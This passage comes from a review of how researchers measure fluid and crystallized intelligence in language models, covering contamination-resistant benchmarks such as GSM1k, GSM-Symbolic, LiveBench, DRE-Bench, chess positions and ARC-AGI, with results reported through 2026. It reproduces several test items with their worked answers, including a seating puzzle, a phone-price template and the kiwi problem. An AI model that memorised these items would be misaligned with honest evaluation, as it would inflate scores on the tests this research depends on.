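| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

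On-the-spot reasoning, the domain closest to Gf, covers deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people believe, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback. It improved more than any other domain between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 had most of the available points for general knowledge and none for reasoning, which fits the idea of a model strong in Gc and weak in Gf. GPT-5 fits that idea much less well. Its largest gap is in storing new memories, because a deployed model's weights do not change as it works.

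The apparent size of the remaining fluid gap depends on which domains count as fluid. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) groups on-the-spot reasoning with working memory and speed, although CHC theory treats these as separate broad abilities. GPT-5 scores 7 out of 10 on reasoning but only 14 out of 30 on this wider group.

The total has a similar weakness, so the profile is more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but CHC theory doesn't require equal weights. GPT-5 would score 63 percent if long-term memory storage were left out, and 97 percent on the first three domains in the table alone.

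It is also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there is no official profile for the much stronger models released since.

### Rating what each task demands

The AGI definition lists abilities and then tasks to test them, whereas ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") rates what each question in existing benchmarks requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced ADeLe in 2025 and was published in *Nature* in 2026.

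ADeLe has 18 scales, each with a written guide to its levels. They include logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, attention and five kinds of knowledge. One scale measures how atypical a question is, which is close to measuring whether a model could have seen it before. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a language model uses the guides to give each question a number on each scale. A question about the shape of a particular molecule would probably rate high on natural science knowledge and low on logical reasoning, while a seating puzzle would rate the other way round.

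For each scale, the researchers then plot the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level of demand. They account for the questions' other demands, so that a hard chemistry question does not lower the score for logic. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time, and its profile consists of its ability levels on all 18 scales.

These levels don't depend on which other models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team considers this the main advantage over factor analysis, which misses any ability that all the models share or all lack. The scales are meant to suit people and animals as well as machines, but the published profiles cover only 15 language models.

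The ratings also show how often benchmarks mix knowledge with reasoning. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities that the designers claimed to measure with those the questions required, and calculated what share of all these abilities appeared on both lists. The highest figure was 40 percent, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks scored zero. This helps explain why factor analyses of benchmark scores have had trouble separating knowledge from reasoning.

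To test whether the ratings can predict success, the team trained a separate program for each model on that model's right and wrong answers. The program estimates the chance that the model will answer a new question correctly, using only the question's ratings. The team scored each program by the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average score across the 15 models was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from new tasks. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.88 and 0.85.

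The small drop on new tasks is good evidence that the ratings capture something general, but it does not show that the 18 abilities are real divisions within the models. Questions that need a lot of knowledge often need a lot of reasoning too, so a program could predict well from overall difficulty alone. The team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on top of it.

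The 15 models are also old, with OpenAI's o1 among the most recent. The first version of ADeLe covers only text, so it can't measure current models' visual weakness, which is their clearest difference from people.

### Do the same tests measure the same abilities?

All comparisons between the abilities of people and models face the objection that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists have a formal version of this requirement, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, express it as:

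F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the underlying ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. An arithmetic test made of English word problems would break this rule. Beginners in English would score lower than native speakers with the same arithmetic ability, because the test also measures English.

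Researchers usually check invariance by fitting the factor model separately in each group, with an intercept for each item. If an item's loadings differ between the groups, the item relates to the ability differently in each. If only the intercepts differ, the item is easier for one group at the same level of ability.

The four-axis model assumes a form of invariance, because it gives each benchmark the same loadings and difficulty for people and language models. This is risky. If VPCT, for example, mainly tests physical intuition in people and sight in models, a single loading on "fluid intelligence" cannot be right for both.

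Models differ most clearly from people on personality questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires. Many questionnaires include statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82). The language models tended to agree with both, so their correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews similar findings, including factor analyses of models' answers that do not recover the five standard human personality traits.

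This problem affects ability tests less, because agreeing with everything doesn't produce right answers. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. Models often showed the same effects as people but made different errors. In one task, the test-taker says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Both models and people were more likely to report a false match when a letter matched one at a different distance. But models also reported a match for 33 percent of other non-matching letters, compared with 7 percent for people.

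The tasks also did not group as theories of human ability suggest. Hou and colleagues sorted them into five groups, including working memory and cognitive control, and tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one. The groups gave no reliable advantage, and about 15 percent of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. In simulated data with groups as distinct as those in one human sample, random groupings rarely did as well as the intended one.

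This is some evidence against invariance, but it isn't decisive. When the researchers directly compared the strength of the grouping in people and models, the difference was within the margin of error. Many of the models were small, and none was a leading commercial system. The models could also see all the earlier letters, while people had to remember them.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that CHC theory and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Reddy gave models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 questions from four CHC abilities and scored every answer twice, once by whether it exactly matched the expected answer and once by whether a language model judged that it contained the right idea. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.175, which Reddy takes as proof of a category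 error.

The results look more like a fault in the scoring. On the Gc questions, every model scored 100 percent on exact match but only 25 to 62 percent from the judge. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must contain the right idea, so the judge's scores should have been at least as high. In Reddy's example, by contrast, a long answer naming Paris as the capital of France fails the exact match but gets credit from the judge. The abstract also gives exact-match accuracy on these questions as both near zero and 100 percent. The judge's instructions, as printed, award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers.

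The IQ scores have similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121 by one formula and 81 by another. Reddy also calculates that the probability of eight models getting perfect scores by chance is about 10⁻¹²⁰, but this treats every answer as a coin toss. Models that knew the answers would get perfect scores too. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether human theories of ability apply to machines.

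The objection from Sühr and colleagues doesn't depend on Reddy's data. One of several replies to it is that full invariance is a very demanding standard. *GYROval* notes that researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether they need it, so some comparisons between people and models may still be useful without it.

Another reply is that many comparisons are only about performance, not hidden abilities. If graduates solve ARC puzzles that a model fails, they perform better on those puzzles, whatever the puzzles measure. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, but object when researchers call the score "intelligence". Olawale Salaudeen, one of them, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so the two positions may be easier to combine than their titles suggest. A model can lack a skill that educated adults have even if the human theory behind the list of skills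 doesn't describe how the model works.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a valid psychological test must measure what it claims to measure, and that its results should also hold in real-world settings. ADeLe partly meets this standard for language models, because its ratings predict success on tasks that were not used to train the predictor.

Sühr and colleagues also point out that researchers can run experiments on language models that would be impossible with people. They can give the same model a question many times with one detail changed, or give different models the same extra training. These experiments can show what a test measures in a model without relying on theories about people. For example, if a model fails a puzzle shown as a picture but solves it when given the same information as text, the picture version was testing the model's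 visual perception.

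## How can a test be built so that stored answers do not help?

A model can retrieve an answer only if its training data contained the question or something close to it. Test designers therefore write new questions, alter old ones, change the rules of a task or replace real facts with invented ones. They usually compare a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar material. A lower score on the unfamiliar material may mean that stored answers helped with the familiar material, but the unfamiliar material may also be harder or the sample too small.

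### Secret and fresh questions

The most direct way is to write a new test that closely matches an old one. GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, has been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 problems similar to GSM8K's without help from a language model, and kept them secret. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit. That is $4 per share, so Lee should sell them at $44 each.

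The comparison works only if the new set, GSM1k, is no harder than GSM8K, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

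Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost all the models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorized the questions.

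A model whose score dropped could do more than recite answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large showed no drop, although the smaller Mistral models did. The researchers think it unlikely that the company removed GSM8K from the training data of its largest model alone, so a strong model may have seen the answers but be able to solve the problems without them.

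Stored answers don't help a model on GSM1k, but stored methods still can, because its writers modeled the questions on those in GSM8K. The questions are also hard to keep secret. To test commercial models, the researchers had to send the questions to the companies' servers, and they promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, relied on replacement instead of permanent secrecy. They planned to replace about a sixth of their questions each month and to keep the newest ones private for a month. Some questions use recent material, such as math competitions, news articles and film plots. Others are puzzles that a computer program generates, like this one (slightly shortened):

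- Three people stand in a row. Each has a different favorite food, nationality and hobby.
- The person who likes garlic is on the far left.
- The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who likes magic tricks.
- The Chinese person is between the person who likes cucumber and the person who likes puzzles.
- What is the Thai person's hobby, if the only other hobby is filmmaking?

The Chinese person must be in the middle. Garlic is on the left, so the cucumber lover is on the right and the puzzle lover is on the left. The Thai person has someone to the left and isn't in the middle, so they must be on the right. The magician must then be in the middle, which leaves filmmaking for the Thai person.

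No model could have stored the answer to a newly generated puzzle. But the method of eliminating possibilities is well known, and developers could make practice material with the existing puzzle generator that White and colleagues adapted.

OpenAI's o1-preview had the best overall score in 2024, at 64.7 percent. Later scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers replace the easiest tasks as well as the oldest ones. They aim for tasks on which top models succeed 30 to 70 percent of the time, so the top score could stay steady even if models improve a lot. The set of tasks has also grown from the original 18 in six categories. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims that a model is the best, used LiveBench data from 21 datasets in seven categories.

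### Before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. If test questions are dated, researchers can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff without writing new ones. White and colleagues cite earlier work on Codeforces, a programming contest site, in which models did far worse on problems published after their cutoffs. On earlier problems, their success rate rose with the number of times a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. Newer problems may be harder, which could explain the drop but not the link with GitHub.

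*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to questions about large software projects. Its questions and accepted answers come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. In one question, a developer gets an error when inserting data into a Cassandra database from a server built with the DropWizard framework. A good answer requires knowledge of the code, the database's settings and how the parts interact.

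Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered a sample of 482 questions without seeing the projects' code, and both models then graded the answers from 1 to 10. Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some of the models' answers reproduced the accepted answers almost word for word.

The researchers put GPT-4o's cutoff at June 1, 2024, but they tested a version released that May, so some of the questions they counted as familiar may have been new to it. That would make the effect of memory look smaller than it was.

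Newer questions may also be harder, since people may have asked the easy ones years ago. Or they may involve recent software that the model has never read about, so it lacks the knowledge to answer but may still reason well. Alebachew and colleagues' results partly address this. When Claude could search the project's code, its average rose from 6.59 to 7.00 on older questions and from 5.44 to 5.68 on newer ones. The gap remained, though the search may have missed the relevant parts of the code. Both models date from 2024, and the study does not measure the gap for current ones.

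### Familiar questions with small changes

Altering a known question gives more control than writing a new one, because most of the question stays the same. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions by adding conditions. One template is about the price of a 60-minute phone call:

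| Version | Rule | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0.60 a minute for 10 minutes, then $0.50 | 6 + 25 = $31 |
| One added condition | The price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes | 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 |
| Two added conditions | There is also a 25 percent discount on bills over $10 | 0.75 × 24 = $18 |

In another version, the researchers added a detail that should not change the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

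The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

The columns measure different things, and most of them provide little evidence about memorization. But Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

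The drop from new names and numbers may be partly noise. A score of *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Gemma's 87 percent on 100 questions, that is 3.4 points, so its 8-point drop is weaker evidence of a real decline than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues' main statistical test treated the score on the original problems as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) criticized this approach, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

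They also took the variation in each model's score across the 50 sets of questions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If Gemma had a 79 percent chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would be about 4.1 points, so random mistakes are enough to explain the variation.

Most models did score lower on the new versions, so there may still be a small real effect. The drop was larger when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Memorization would produce this pattern, because a stored answer stays correct when only the names change. However, new numbers also require a new calculation. The altered problems had somewhat more three-digit answers than GSM8K, although two of the models could add numbers of that size almost perfectly when tested.

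Added conditions make a problem harder for anyone, so the larger drops in that column don't show that the models had memorized the originals. Scores for o1-preview barely changed, which suggests that this weakness was already disappearing in 2024.

The details meant to be irrelevant caused the largest drops, but some of them could reasonably seem relevant. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated this test with leading models from 2026. The effect became much smaller after its author removed questions in which the added detail might change the calculation, which suggests that much of the apparent failure came from reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

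Reasoning models from 2025 failed more clearly on other altered questions. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ten of these models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, 158 simple Chinese questions with subtle edits. The models averaged 28 percent. One question was how many corners a square has after someone removes a side. The expected answer is four, but models may say five, which would be right if someone had cut off a corner. An error like this is better evidence of retrieval than a low score alone, because the wrong answer would be correct for a similar question. Even when the prompt included the correct answer, the models got only 85 percent right.

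The most recent evidence suggests that this weakness is now much smaller on easy math. In the study by Kelly and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon at its higher reasoning setting answered every variant correctly on every attempt in 98 percent of the math and symbol groups. A model that depended on the exact wording or numbers could not do that.

### Changed and invented rules

A small edit usually leaves the solution method intact. Changing a rule can make the usual method give the wrong answer. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the idea as a function that depends on both the question and the world in which it applies:

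answer = *f*(question, world)

The researcher keeps the question and the type of task but changes the rules that determine the answer. For example, 25 + 47 is 72 in base 10. In base 9, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1 to get 73. A model that has learned only how to add in base 10 will output 72, while one that understands carrying can apply it in base 9.

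*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used 11 tasks of this kind to test GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. A separate question tested whether they understood the new rule. In the base 9 example, this question could be which number comes after 8. GPT-4 usually passed this check and still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot explain most of its drop.

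However, the models mostly did better than guessing, so their skills partly carried over. According to the survey, they often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily between tasks. The comparison doesn't show how unusual this is, since people would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9. A better test of novel reasoning would compare the models with people who had practiced the usual rule and had just learned the new one. The models also predate the reasoning models of late 2024, so the size of their drop is out of date.

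*KOR-Bench* (2024) aims to test "knowledge-orthogonal" reasoning, which does not depend on what the model already knows. A test can do this with invented rules. Suppose it defines a ★ b as 3a + b and asks for 4 ★ 5. The model can't have memorized a result for a symbol the test has just defined, but it still needs ordinary multiplication and addition to get the answer, 17. An invented rule can make particular facts useless, but a model always needs some stored knowledge to understand and apply the rule.

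### Generated puzzles with adjustable difficulty

If a program generates the puzzles, researchers can also vary the difficulty while keeping the rule the same. A model that has learned to move a shape two squares should be able to move it 20. In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built DRE-Bench on this principle. Its 36 tasks use grids of numbers, a format borrowed from the ARC puzzles.

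In one task, a shape moves to the left. The model sees a few pairs of grids from before and after the move, infers the rule and writes out the result for a new grid. One program generates the starting grid and a distance from 1 to 30 squares. Another computes the correct result, so the researchers can produce as many puzzles as they like without writing the answers by hand. A model's answer counts only if every square is right.

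The researchers sorted the tasks into four levels taken from a psychological study of what makes such puzzles hard. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Level | Examples of rules | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Size, count, shape | 51 | 59 | 62 |
| Spatial | Move, rotate, reflect | 10 | 58 | 59 |
| Sequential | Categorize, sort, plan | 8 | 44 | 29 |
| Conceptual | Gravity, reflection of light, expansion | 0 | 8 | 3 |

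On planning tasks, most models failed once a puzzle needed two steps. The researchers conclude that models were still far from true fluid intelligence.

The lowest scores are not the best evidence for this, because they come from the conceptual tasks, which require some physics. The researchers say these tasks test both knowledge of scientific concepts (Gc) and abstract reasoning (Gf).

Some results also suggest that models have trouble with the grid format. Claude 3.7 moved shapes down correctly 95 percent of the time but moved them right correctly only 44 percent of the time, although the rules are equally simple. If the model reads the grid row by row, moving a shape down mostly means copying rows to a new place, while moving it right means changing each row. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because o1-mini did better at moving shapes right (57.5 percent) than down (34 percent).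 A model that understands how to move a shape may still fail to write the grid correctly.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The design is still useful for testing newer ones, because researchers can make the puzzles harder when scores approach 100 percent. But developers can generate training puzzles the same way, so a future high score might reflect thousands of practice examples for each rule.

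### Chess positions from familiar to random

Most tests treat a question as either seen or unseen. In chess, researchers can grade how familiar a position is likely to be without access to the training data, because large databases record which positions occur in real games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

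- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between masters.
- Less familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and did not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Thousands of books and websites discuss how Black should reply after both players advance the pawn in front of the king two squares and White brings out a knight. No book discusses a position with randomly scattered pieces, but a knight still moves the same way.

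The researchers therefore counted illegal moves. The best move may be harder to find in strange positions, but the rules for legal moves stay the same. The table shows the share of illegal moves for two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Less familiar | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 51.6% | 72.0% |

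Gemini's result is easier to interpret than Claude's because fewer than 1 percent of its answers had notation errors. The researchers also counted a move as illegal if the model wrote it in invalid notation, which Claude did in 14.4 percent of its answers across all sets, or about 216 times. Claude gave only about 96 illegal answers in the two more familiar sets combined, so at least 120 of its 360 illegal answers in the unfamiliar set must have been notation errors. The researchers report that the overall pattern also held when they used a different notation.

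They measured the quality of moves in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. A chess program, Stockfish, estimated how good the position was before and after each move:

loss = position's value before the move − its value after the move

The loss per move can't go below 0 or above 1,000 centipawns, and an illegal move counts as 1,000. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 51 centipawns per move in familiar positions and about 846 in unfamiliar ones. With moderate reasoning, the losses fell to 12 and 299.

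Pleiss and colleagues point out that reasoning widened the relative gap, from about 16 times the loss in familiar positions to about 25 times. They suggest that reasoning may mainly help models use what they already know. But the absolute gap shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287, and the ratio grew only because the loss in familiar positions was close to zero. The same numbers could support the claim that reasoning helps most where memory helps least. On either reading, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning clearly still played much worse in unfamiliar positions.

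Part of the gap may also come from difficulty reading the board. A model that recognizes an opening may know where the pieces are without decoding the line of text, but in a random position it has to work out every square. The researchers did not test other ways of describing the board or compare the models with human players, and they acknowledge that the random positions may require harder calculations. The illegal moves are strong evidence that the models did not apply the rules reliably at low reasoning settings, but the study did not test Claude or Gemini with more reasoning.

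### Real and invented documents

Some questions come with all the information needed to answer them, but a model may still draw on what it knows about the subject. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers.

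The new details had to be consistent with each other. Suppose an article says that an accident caused 14 casualties, with 9 people injured and 5 dead. A fictitious version might change these numbers to 17, 11 and 6, since the injured and dead still add up to the total. If a question asks how many more people were injured than killed, the answer changes from 4 to 5. The question requires the same reasoning, and the document contains all the information needed to answer it.

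Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the nine models, but its accuracy fell from 95.7 percent on the real documents to 92.3 percent on the fictitious ones. Although this drop is small, it means the model made 78 percent more errors. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Direct recall of real-world facts was not the main reason the models failed on the fictitious documents. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the real fact, as an answer of 4 instead of 5 would in the accident example.

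Recall may still have contributed to the higher scores on the real documents. Stored facts could have helped a model detect a mistake about the real Apollo program, but it had no such facts to check a fictitious program against. It would then make more errors on the fictitious version without ever repeating the real answer.

Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same in both versions. If strange names had simply made the documents harder to follow, we might expect these scores to fall as well. But all nine models did worse at copying out directly stated details when those details had changed. That task needs almost no reasoning, so part of the effect may come from reading unfamiliar material.

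More reasoning did not remove the gap. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, and it did not differ significantly between effort levels. Familiarity therefore still affects fairly recent models, but far less than the drops in earlier studies might suggest.

### Why a new question may not need new reasoning

All these designs can make it hard or impossible for a model to retrieve a complete answer, but the model may still have learned the method. For example, enough practice with puzzles about people in a row can make new ones routine, as in the thought experiment by Nwadike and colleagues.

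Developers can deliberately give models that practice. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, and other researchers have released or promised the code that generates their tests. Publication lets others check the results, but it also makes it easy to produce training questions that resemble the test without copying any of it. A filter that removes exact copies of test questions from the training data would miss them.

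Training a model on problems similar to those in a test does not always teach it a general method. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added condition. It got slightly better at new problems of the same kind but worse at problems with two added conditions. A test that used only problems with one added condition would have appeared to show an improvement in reasoning.

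A high score on new questions shows that the model did not need to have stored those particular answers, but not whether it worked out a method or applied one it had practiced. A low score doesn't prove that the model relies on memory unless researchers can rule out that the new questions were harder or ambiguously worded, or that the model had trouble with the format.

One reply is that people also learn methods and apply them to new cases. School math exams change the numbers in familiar types of problem, and we don't regard students who solve them as reciting. Engineers and doctors spend much of their time applying methods that others invented. A model that can do the same reliably has a useful ability, and it seems unfair to demand that it invent a method for every question when we don't ask that of people.

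This is a good reply to the claim that such models merely memorize, but applying a learned method is still not novel reasoning. Learned methods count as Gc in people too. A model may also get far more practice, training on hundreds of thousands of problems of one type when a student might solve a few hundred.

Tests that add steps, change a rule or move gradually away from familiar chess positions can measure how far a learned method extends beyond the cases the model practiced. They are more informative than a fresh set of ordinary questions, which cannot measure this. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a player who has really learned the rules of chess should follow them equally well in any position. When it used little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash broke the rules in about one in 500 familiar positions and more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

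## What happened on the ARC puzzles, which were designed to measure fluid intelligence?

The best-known attempt to measure fluid intelligence (Gf) in AI systems is ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks made of unfamiliar puzzles. It grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can improve skill by adding training data. A system that learns very slowly can still become excellent at Go if it plays enough games, but its skill at Go is weak evidence of how it would handle a game it had never seen.

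Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without the technical details, the definition is a ratio averaged over many tasks:

intelligence = how far the new task is from what the system already knows ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people reach the same level at a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. A test of skill would rate them equally, but Chollet's definition of intelligence rates the first person much higher if neither had played similar games before. To make that condition easier to meet, the ARC puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. They use no language and no facts about the world.

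### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Suppose the first grids contain green outlines on a black background, and in the second grids the space inside each outline is yellow, except in one pair where an outline has a gap and the space inside it stays black. The rule is to fill only closed outlines with yellow. The next puzzle will have a different rule, so remembering this one doesn't help much.

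Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet says GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 75.7 percent on puzzles it had not seen, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format but require more steps of reasoning, and a typical one takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. Chollet's organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, also runs yearly competitions for open-source systems. The best entry of 2025 solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

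At that time ARC Prize thought that language models had some fluid intelligence, but an odd and limited kind. It argued that reasoning models succeed where the model already has a lot of knowledge about the subject and a computer can check the answers during training. The 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* repeats this analysis. ARC Prize contrasted this with people, whose ability to reason is "not bound by domain knowledge". That contrast is too sharp, because people also reason better about subjects they know. Kievit and colleagues also found that young people with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning.

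Scores soon rose a great deal. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November. The competition systems, which must run offline on limited hardware, caught up in the same year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent.

ARC Prize suspects that leading models improved partly through practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, check the solutions by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colors. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's color code. This is good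 evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that it had practiced on millions of similar puzzles, because the color code appears wherever people discuss ARC.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another depends on mirror reflections. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

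The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other ARC games. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and, by design, have different mechanics.

Scores depend on action efficiency, which is how many moves a player needs on first meeting a game. Reasoning between moves is free. For each level that the model completes:

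level score = (human baseline ÷ model's number of actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. Beating the baseline earns only a small bonus. Later levels also count for more, as in this made-up game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
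|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5 |

The model finished three of the five levels, but its game score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) ÷ 15, or about 11 percent. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore reflect either slow progress or no progress.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people, out of about ten who tried, completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved one public game but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

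### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The table shows how scores on the games rose during 2026. The harness is the software around the model that controls what information the model receives and retains.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch version | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version at the time | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official version at the time | 30.2% |
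| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two September harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own system for managing memory. OpenAI's system preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

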